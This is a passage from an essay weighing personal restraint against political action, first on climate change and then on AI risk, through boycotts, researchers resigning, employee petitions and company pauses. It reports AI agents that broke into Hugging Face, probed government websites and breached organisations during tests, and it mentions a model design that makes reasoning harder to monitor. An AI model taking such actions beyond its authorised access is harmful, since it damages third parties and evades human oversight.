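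This result makes it unlikely that people were mainly punishing hypocrisy. They treated the ambassador's panels as evidence of what he really believed. The result also suggests that an organiser can have a good excuse. If Ruth can show her neighbours that she would install panels if not for the tree next door, she may persuade them almost as well as if she had installed some.

A third experiment, with 1,206 participants, tested rarer behaviours, such as buying only used goods and paying to offset flight emissions. Again, people said they were more willing to do these things if the organiser did them, but the effect was less than half as large as in the first experiment.

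This supports Hourdequin's claim that private conduct spreads, but it's weaker evidence for her claim that restraint spreads. Most people who buy solar panels start saving money within a few years, so a neighbour has a selfish reason to copy them, whereas he loses something if he copies Ruth in giving up a holiday abroad. Neither the field study nor the experiments measured support for regulation. Ruth shows that she takes emissions seriously by giving up flights, but that doesn't show that a carbon tax would work.

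Others can learn from a person's conduct only if they know about it. Visibility may also encourage people to act. Carattini (2022) tested Facebook advertisements for peer-to-peer solar power and found up to 30% more interest when the advertisements mentioned "green reports" that would make participation visible. But people may also act to prove something to themselves, which doesn't require an audience. Bollinger, Gillingham and Kirkpatrick, in *Self- and Social Signaling*, separate this motive from the desire to be seen by using differences in how visible solar panels would be on a given house in California.

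### An advocate's energy bill

In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber come closest to testing whether an advocate's restraint helps a campaign for regulation. In 2017, they asked 3,646 online participants in the United States to imagine a talk in which a distinguished climate researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or better public transport. An audience member then asked how much energy the researcher used at home. In one version he had a modest house and a low energy bill, while in the other he had a large house and a high bill, and hadn't bought efficient appliances.

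The researcher's answer strongly affected how credible he seemed. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated the thrifty researcher 0.51 on average and the wasteful one 0.07. The effect on support for his policy was much smaller, at about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. This is equivalent to one person in five moving one step, such as from neutral to mild support. The effect on support appeared for five of the six policies. The exception was renewable energy, where support was high in both versions and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

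But in every version, the researcher also told his audience to fly less and use less energy at home, so the wasteful researcher was ignoring his own advice. Someone who campaigns only for a carbon tax gives no such advice, and her audience might forgive a high energy bill more easily. Sinnott-Armstrong's taxpayer likewise doesn't tell anyone else to refuse the tax break. The experiment doesn't test advocates who ask only for a change in policy. It also compares a thrifty person with a wasteful one, so it can't show whether a campaigner with an ordinary energy bill would gain anything by lowering it.

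In a second experiment, with 1,772 participants, Attari and colleagues tested whether a wasteful researcher could recover his credibility. Participants found him about as credible as a researcher with a low footprint if he had made changes as small as fitting efficient light bulbs and adjusting his thermostat. This fits Johnson's later position, that campaigners should make limited cuts to support their organising, better than it fits a duty to cut emissions to a fair share. If small changes satisfy her audience, Ruth has no political reason to reduce her emissions from 15 tonnes to 2.

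These experiments measured only what people said after reading a story. Attari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how stated support translates into political action. They also cite research showing that legislators respond more to organised activists than to public opinion. If so, an advocate's low energy bill may matter more if it persuades one stranger to join the campaign than if it makes a hundred slightly more supportive of a tax.

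### Should philosophers keep quiet?

If people cut back less when they believe their emissions make no difference, philosophers who argue for that belief could be doing harm. Leaving aside whether the belief is true, Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, think many people hold it and that it could be a major reason emissions aren't falling. They doubt refuting the belief would help much, because many people who accept that their emissions do some harm still think the harm is too small to justify a sacrifice.

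Voiron and Puumala write for act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results. An act consequentialist who thinks one person's emissions do no harm has no climate-related reason to tell that person to cut them, but he does have a reason to want millions of people to believe they should cut theirs. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it could sometimes be right to conceal one's real moral views, an idea he called esoteric morality. Voiron and Puumala apply this idea to the climate.

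Their consequentialist can conceal his views in three ways. He can promote moral principles he doesn't accept, such as Hourdequin's and Hedberg's claim that integrity requires personal restraint. He can exaggerate a harm he thinks is real. For example, they find Fragnière's distinction between spread and concentrated harm highly persuasive, but suggest that the public might do better to hear a simple estimate, such as Nolt's figure of two victims per American. Or he can refrain from criticising arguments for restraint that he thinks are wrong.

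They set three limits on this strategy: nobody may deceive people about climate science, it should target only luxury emissions, and researchers may not use it at all, because people would stop trusting research. They aren't quite consistent about the last limit, since elsewhere they imagine a consequentialist philosopher advocating principles he rejects. But if we take the ban literally, Sinnott-Armstrong was free to publish his defence of the Sunday drive, and only people outside research need to consider keeping quiet.

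One objection is that this is no longer a secret, because politicians openly excuse inaction by saying their countries' emissions are too small to matter. Voiron and Puumala reply that only the speaker's intentions have to stay secret, since nobody can tell whether he sincerely holds the principle he recommends. But this uncertainty also harms sincere advocates, because anyone who knows that some people defend restraint without believing in it has a reason to discount everyone who defends it.

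The solar experiments show how badly exposure could go for a consequentialist who preaches restraint but privately thinks it pointless. Once someone overhears him, he is in the position of the ambassador who had panels but doubted them. He would do even worse if he urged everyone to cut back and then secretly flew to a distant island, another possibility that Voiron and Puumala acknowledge.

Another objection is that moral principles should be justifiable to the people they apply to. Voiron and Puumala answer that their strategy coerces nobody, and that democracies can publicly justify having intelligence agencies that work in secret. However, a parliament can supervise an intelligence agency, while nobody supervises private individuals who decide what everyone else should believe about morality.

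The objection closest to Johnson's is that a focus on private behaviour distracts people from structural change. Voiron and Puumala reply that changes in behaviour are also necessary. They cite an estimate that French people could cut their average footprint of 10.8 tonnes by 2.8 tonnes through steps such as eating less meat, driving less and renovating their homes, which is nearly a third of the reduction needed to reach 2 tonnes. They accept that distraction is a serious danger, and recommend constantly insisting on both kinds of change. They give priority to promoting political change where that is more efficient.

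Honesty about how little personal restraint achieves may also do less harm than feared. In the carbon tax experiment, telling people that the green default would do little made them more willing to support the tax, and about as many still supported the default. Supporting a default is much easier than giving up a flight, so someone who hears that her flight hardly matters may well keep flying. But a philosopher who thinks individual flights hardly matter can say so and add that a law would matter a great deal. The experiment gives some reason to expect that this honest message would increase support for the law.

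### A campaigner's restraint and a public campaign

Together, the experiments suggest different advice for Ruth and for an organisation that wants the whole public to cut back. Ruth is already committed to a carbon tax, so she is unlikely to treat her own restraint as a substitute for it. Her audience may find her more credible if it can see that she uses less energy, and modest changes are probably enough. Restraint that nobody knows about can't make her more credible, but it probably won't weaken her commitment either.

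A public campaign also reaches people who haven't decided whether they support regulation. It is most likely to reduce their support if it prompts them to dwell on what they've already done, leaves them thinking this is enough, and is followed by a policy they expect to pay for. The risk is lower if the campaign explains how much remains to be done, or if industry would pay for the policy.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the policy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a campaign gets each resident to cut half a tonne of carbon dioxide a year, and that a proposed law would cut 5 tonnes per resident. The campaign does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than ten percentage points. A slight loss of support could lower it that much in a close vote, but would hardly matter if the law was sure to pass or had no chance.

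The evidence that personal restraint replaces support for regulation consists of stated attitudes, including those in the Japan and New Zealand surveys and the green default experiments. So does the evidence that an advocate's energy use affects support for policy. The Connecticut field study measured behaviour, but only purchases of solar panels. None of these experiments observed whether people who cut back later voted differently, gave less to a campaign or stopped attending meetings. Johnson mainly feared that restraint would take the place of organising. Stated attitudes don't establish this, because someone who opposes a tax increase in a survey may never have been likely to organise for one.

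## Should people worried about AI stop using it, quit their jobs or press for regulation?

Few authors seem to have applied the argument for political action over personal abstention to the risks of AI. The closest example is Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, which criticises companies for blaming users when chatbots do harm. It compares this with climate change, where talk of responsible consumption drew attention away from politics. An article on the website Big Medium similarly argues that one person's refusal to use AI will hardly affect the companies, so she may as well use it where it helps and put her outrage into organised political action.

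Johnson, Sinnott-Armstrong and Cripps developed their arguments about climate change, and the applications to AI below are not theirs. One company could conceivably lose control of a dangerous AI system by itself, whereas no single herder can ruin a pasture. But that company still depends on millions of customers and thousands of employees, each of whom can ask what difference she makes.

The answer may depend on how small a person's contribution is, whether someone else would replace it, what she would give up, and whether there is an agreement to hold back. These factors differ a good deal between a customer, an engineer and a citizen who is neither.

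### Twenty dollars a month

Joan pays $20 a month for a chatbot and fears that its maker is racing to build systems nobody can control. If she cancels, the company loses $240 a year. No new customer takes her place, but the company can cover the loss by selling slightly more stock if investors will buy it.

The company probably won't notice Joan's protest either. Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* describes a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The researchers estimated that only 20% to 45% of paying customers stay with a provider for a year. Some who leave may return, and card records don't show why they left. She is in much the same position as Johnson's herder, whose neighbours can't tell whether he is making a point or is short of money.

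How much Joan gives up depends on whether she switches to another chatbot or stops using them altogether. The Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, quoted in *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, says it takes ten seconds to switch to another that is just as good. But if Joan is worried about the AI race, switching only moves her $20 to another competitor in it. Giving up chatbots altogether could be a real sacrifice if she relies on one for work.

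The argument against unilateral restraint fits Joan better than it fits most drivers. Her contribution is tiny, investors can replace it, and no agreement requires her to stop. But she could cancel and give the $240 to a campaign for regulation, which would turn her restraint into political action.

Joan might also have reasons to cancel her subscription that don't depend on the result. In *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that most people would avoid a restaurant whose owner had killed a family, even if he had acted recklessly rather than maliciously. Another concedes that one more subscriber makes little difference, but says that consumers have no other leverage. Joan may have no other leverage as a consumer, but she can also vote.

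The philosopher Clinton Castro gives a different kind of reason to abstain. In a co-written paper, he argues that students can owe it to themselves not to let a chatbot write their humanities papers. Even this private duty depends on institutions, because it holds only if instructors have enough support to set assignments worth writing.

If Joan keeps her subscription while campaigning, someone will probably call her a hypocrite. According to Tom's Guide's *Would you give up ChatGPT to stop AI data centers?*, the chief executive Cyrus Beschloss made this complaint about people who oppose data centres and use AI. One Reddit commenter replied, "I use 3 regularly and would welcome their destruction." That position is consistent, like that of Sinnott-Armstrong's taxpayer, who claims a tax break he wants abolished. Keeping her subscription may still hurt Joan's credibility if she also urges other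 people to cancel theirs.

### QuitGPT

Joan could instead cancel together with other people. The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Donald Trump. Early on, organisers told TechRadar that more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel (*The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*). The campaign grew quickly when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. On 2 March, *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reported a claim of 1.5 million participants, and the organisers later claimed 2.5 million.

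These figures are hard to interpret. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million includes people who only pledged to stop or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had quit, they would have been fewer than three in a thousand of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* gives better evidence, reporting that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% after the Pentagon deal, while downloads fell by 13%. But Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was gaining customers at the same time.

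In psstpsst's *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers of the OpenAI boycott demand that the company's executives stop donating to Trump and to technology companies' political funds, and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They promise to end the boycott once OpenAI has met these demands and someone has verified it.

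QuitGPT is a form of organised abstention. When many customers cancel and the campaign publishes its demands, the company can see what would bring them back, which it could not learn from a single cancellation. The organisers also kept the sacrifice small. The website of Resist and Unsubscribe, a related campaign, cites them for the view that the most effective boycotts have been narrow and easy.

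The boycott's demands don't mention the race to build more powerful AI, so someone who joins because of that race is supporting a different cause. The boycott's effect on OpenAI is unclear. In June 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) still described a movement urging people to leave. Brockman later scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, the kind of donation the boycotters oppose. But *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) links that decision to criticism from AI researchers and doesn't mention the boycott.

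The hunger strikers outside AI companies in September 2025 gave up food rather than AI, which makes their protest different from the usual kind of abstention. Going without food does nothing directly to slow the technology, so it can work only by showing others how seriously the strikers take the danger.

### An engineer who can be replaced, and one who can't

Hanna trains models at a leading AI company and thinks they may become dangerous. She is less like a driver in traffic than Joan is, because drivers have no common plan, while Hanna knowingly helps carry out her employer's. She also differs from Glover's bean raiders, because nobody at the company intends a catastrophe. Still, someone who takes part in a joint project usually bears more responsibility than someone whose separate act merely adds to a total.

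How much difference Hanna makes by quitting depends on how hard she is to replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company fills her post after three months with someone who works 90% as fast. It would lose about a third of a year's work in the first year and a tenth in each later year. If Hanna has a rare skill, the company might take a year to find someone half as good. It would then lose all her work in the first year and half of it in each later year.

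Even the ordinary case understates how much Hanna's departure affects the industry. If the company hires her replacement from a competitor, that competitor has a vacancy. The industry recovers the lost work only when someone new enters it, and Curi reports that the best researchers are in extremely short supply. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

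Johnson's argument applies to people whose restraint has no reasonable prospect of achieving anything. It largely excludes a specialist with rare skills, who could delay a dangerous project by herself if she quit. But she would also give up an unusual amount of money, and Johnson thinks a large enough sacrifice can override an obligation.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, an AI researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), the Associated Press quotes his accusation that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

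Coxon didn't expect his departure to slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays his comment to the Wall Street Journal that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government action or a coordinated slowdown. He also asked other researchers to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports, and suggested agreements between rival companies or a temporary ban on some advances.

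Coxon accepted most of Johnson's reasoning but quit anyway. Johnson criticizes the herder who holds back for saying nothing to the other herders. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and his resignation was mainly a way to get them to listen.

Other researchers had already resigned with public warnings. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described several departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, argues that Coxon's resignation was different because important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on whether AI systems do what people intend. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct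 and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that within days, some employees were urging executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called for a slower pace that week. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe how public attention surged after Coxon's post and how the executives' statements then increased it. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported a petition about the pace of AI.

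### Pacing the Frontier

Coxon had also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. A 2024 letter from AI company employees, reported by The Hill, had 13.

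The signatories' reasoning is close to Johnson's. The letter describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* includes 70 comments. In one, Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic writes, "We can't do this unless everyone does." In another, Jeff Klingner of Google writes that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies, in China and America, see that the rest also want to slow down. Lawford-Smith's consumers face the same problem. Each holds back because she thinks nobody else would join her.

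A signature is a weak signal, though, because nobody who signed promised to refuse any work, even on condition that people elsewhere did the same. Many also risked little with their employers, since Anthropic's chief executive signed and, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI helped shape the wording. But 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so some must have thought that signing openly could harm them.

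Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by the evening of publication, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. The estimate is rough because it uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz praises the letter's vague wording because it let people sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed soon. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thinks the wording plays down the danger. He writes that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this badly about its safety.

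Both may be right, because a letter worded to attract a thousand signatures can't commit its signers to much. The known results so far are endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The employers' support makes the request more credible in Washington, but it also means the letter put little pressure on the companies.

### Should Hanna leave?

In late 2026, the bloggers Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz argued publicly over this question. Alexander criticised what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Alexander thinks that without a pause, people's safety will depend on how seriously AI companies take the danger, and that the companies will take it less seriously if everyone who is worried has left.

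Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. On this view, Hanna's complicity is itself a reason to quit. A colleague might do the work in her place, but the pharmacist is replaceable too, since the Sudafed customers can buy their ingredients next door.

Hanna also has two practical reasons to leave. Her employer would lose her skills, at least until it replaced her, and giving up her salary to leave would show outsiders that she believed her own warnings. If she said her company might kill everyone but kept working there, people would wonder why she stayed.

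A third worry is that staying may distort her judgement. *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that such jobs gradually corrupt people's judgement. A commenter suggests that those who take one anyway could live on much less than they earn, keep friends outside the company, and publicly state in advance what would make them consider leaving.

The most common reply is that anyone who quits will be replaced. In *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which pleads with readers to quit, someone answers that if Hanna quit, her successor would probably be almost as good at research and care far less about the danger. Her work would hardly slow down, but her employer would lose one of the people who might one day persuade it to pause.

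Staff who stay seem to have some influence. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. Public opposition to AI was also growing, so the employees may be claiming too much credit.

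People inside also know things that outsiders don't. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, including two safety researchers who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it remains committed to outside evaluation. Whichever account is correct, Hanna can't assume she will keep her access if she uses it to criticise her employer.

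The two strategies also depend on each other. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that internal objections work partly because companies fear losing staff. That fear would fade if nobody ever left. Coxon's warning, in turn, was more convincing because people who had stayed said he was right. So Hanna can use Cripps's steps and ask which role has too few people. If she does routine work, has no say in decisions and can explain the danger well in public, she should probably leave. If executives listen to her and her likely successor wouldn't care, she has a good reason to stay, though she should decide in advance what would make her leave.

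The political argument can't justify helping to build the models while keeping quiet. Joe Carlsmith, for example, combined working at an AI company with political action. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained his decision to take a job shaping Claude's character, and the following July he signed "Pacing the Frontier".

### Refusing work together

Instead of leaving alone or staying on her employer's terms, Hanna could join her colleagues in threatening to quit or refusing certain work. Alexander recommends this in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. He thinks that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required.

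In his example, OpenAI tells its researchers to switch to a design that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. The researchers want to refuse, but the company says Anthropic will build it first. They then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If both groups agree to refuse, neither company has to fear that the other will build it first.

Alexander adds that deals between unions face less legal scrutiny than deals between companies. This could help because Isaac and Conger report that AI companies fear competition law would stop them from agreeing to slow down. He admits that his example may be borderline legal. American law generally protects workers who strike over their working conditions, but they can lose that protection if they strike purely over a danger to the public. This would be a serious risk for most workers, but Alexander thinks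 leading researchers can accept it because firing them would be expensive and embarrassing.

Outsiders can carry on despite such a pact, which is the usual weakness of organised abstention. Alexander names Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as firms that could still build the design. If the next company is six months behind, the pact delays the design by about six months, unless others join. Alexander hopes that governments would use the pact as the starting point for a binding agreement, in which case the strike would also help fulfil the duty to promote a political solution.

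An organised refusal suits people who are hard to replace. If Hanna's team does routine work, her employer can replace them during the strike, and her position is then closer to Joan's.

### A citizen with five hours a week

Ruth, the bookkeeper, doesn't pay for a chatbot or work for an AI company, so she has almost nothing to give up. Neither Cripps's argument from harm nor Kahn's duty of precaution applies to her. She could still have a duty to help under Johnson's argument from the common good or Cripps's argument from aid.

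Cripps argues that younger people owe it to one another to organise on climate change, and this argument may apply to more people in the case of AI. If AI could kill everyone, as Coxon says many of its developers believe, then people of all ages, including those developers, share an interest in preventing that.

A large international survey gives some support for asking governments to act, but not for asking much of Ruth. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups are for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated highest, and governments, regulators and standards bodies also rated highly. The paper warns that the people AI affects lack the power to reduce the risks themselves, and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability. This is a good reason not to blame Ruth for what AI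 companies do, though it doesn't excuse her from asking those with more power to act.

Many people already share Ruth's concern. In an August 2026 Pew survey cited by Tom's Guide, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. An open letter against building superintelligence had over 50,000 signatures in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. One more signature would add very little, so she would probably do better to use her five hours trying to persuade a legislator who is undecided on a particular bill.

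She would have to find out what the bill does. Wiblin objects to a draft federal law that he says Anthropic circulated, because it would make it very hard for the government to halt dangerous training and would stop states from requiring safety plans. Someone who asked only for "AI regulation" might help pass a law that she would oppose if she read it.

Wiblin also warns that events may move too fast for legislation. If so, Ruth could try to make it safer for people like Hanna to speak out. Alexander mentions Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to worried technology workers. He says companies can identify a whistleblower by checking how often each employee opened a leaked document, so an engineer who acts without advice may soon lose her job. Ruth has no inside information to reveal, but she could donate to such a group or press her legislator to protect whistleblowers.

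## Should an AI company stop alone or press for rules that bind all?

Hanna's employer has a similar choice. If its leaders think AI is advancing too fast, they can slow down alone, or keep going and press for rules that would slow everyone. Johnson's brief remarks on companies apply here. He thought nobody could expect a company to pay for costly environmental protection voluntarily, because it would fall behind its competitors and might not survive. He also thought that companies fully deserve condemnation if they actively oppose agreements that would "level the playing field."

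"Nobody can expect" could be a prediction that companies won't hold back or a moral claim that they have no duty to. The events of 2026 are a fairly good test of the prediction, but they bear on the moral claim only by showing what a company loses by holding back and whether its rivals benefit.

Johnson allowed for exceptions, since a company may gain by acting early if its customers approve, or if it expects a law that will soon require the same of its rivals. If the law never comes, the company won't normally recover what it spent, so once it has moved early, it has a selfish reason to want the law.

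### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This promise was unilateral, since it applied whatever other companies did.

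Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. It attributes this to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, it argues, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on leading models.

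This goes further than Johnson's argument that a herder who holds back alone achieves nothing, because Anthropic claims that a developer who pauses alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic withdrew its pledge because of this risk, but concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A company acting alone might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards. RAND, a research organisation, described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

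Anthropic's old policy already required a company that couldn't build the safeguards to pause. So although inability is normally a good excuse, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, Anthropic still needs the argument about competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made that argument to TIME, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

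Critics had already questioned how firm the company's commitments were. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safeguards without defining the fourth as fully as it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company defending the new version, points out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This fairly answers the charge of breaking a promise, but it means the pledge was always more conditional than it looked. A later edition of the policy lists four more revisions by July 2026.

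According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's promise to slow down only if every rival did the same "never has to be kept, because one of them never will". A company could avoid this problem by promising to slow down once enough rivals, rather than all of them, agree to do the same. For the ten herders, a pact among six was enough to leave its members better off than if everyone overgrazed.

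The original policy did influence others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. This supports Hourdequin's view that one party's conduct can spread. However, writing a framework costs a company little, so its spread doesn't show that competitors would also have copied an expensive pause.

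### What the companies stopped in 2026

Within six months of the change, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work anyway. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press covered a broader pause at OpenAI in September, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model. The main account of Anthropic's decisions in November is The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

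| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and reward that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
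| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed date |

Most of these pauses, unlike a herder's restraint, stopped damage that a company was doing by itself. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and, according to the Associated Press, probed US government websites. Anthropic's models had breached real organisations during badly configured tests. Stopping such damage isn't a futile sacrifice for a shared resource, and Johnson never excused anyone from it.

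Anthropic's delay in November is a better test, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it. The company used the time to move staff to security work and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

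Anthropic had also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. He has an interest in stressing such sacrifices, though a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

There is no good evidence that a rival gained from any of these pauses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them leads a ranking of coding agents. But Anthropic's delayed training run was not due to start until November, so the delay can hardly explain a Google release that month. If the delay makes Anthropic lose ground, the loss should appear when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

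The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's business either. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The company had already released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. So Johnson's prediction fails for pauses of a few weeks, at least at companies this rich. A pause of a year might still threaten a company's survival, and no leading developer has tried one.

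### Three steps, one of them taken alone

Between those two rounds of pauses, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry should slow down. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to check that they had done so, but he didn't propose halting training.

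His first step is for each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access its employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

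Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies.

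Amodei's first step, letting inspectors in, is easier to defend on Johnson's terms than a pause, because it helps build the monitoring that an agreement to slow down needs and isn't really restraint. When a company lets inspectors in before any agreement exists, its rivals also learn that someone could catch it cheating. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says that voluntary standards will work better if permanent evaluators can verify them.

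The resulting arrangement was unusual, but weaker than "employee-like access" suggests. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems by mid-October. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. The two companies also choose their own evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the companies' wish to protect their secrets has partly weakened it.

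The other steps need governments to act, and the first responses were discouraging. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

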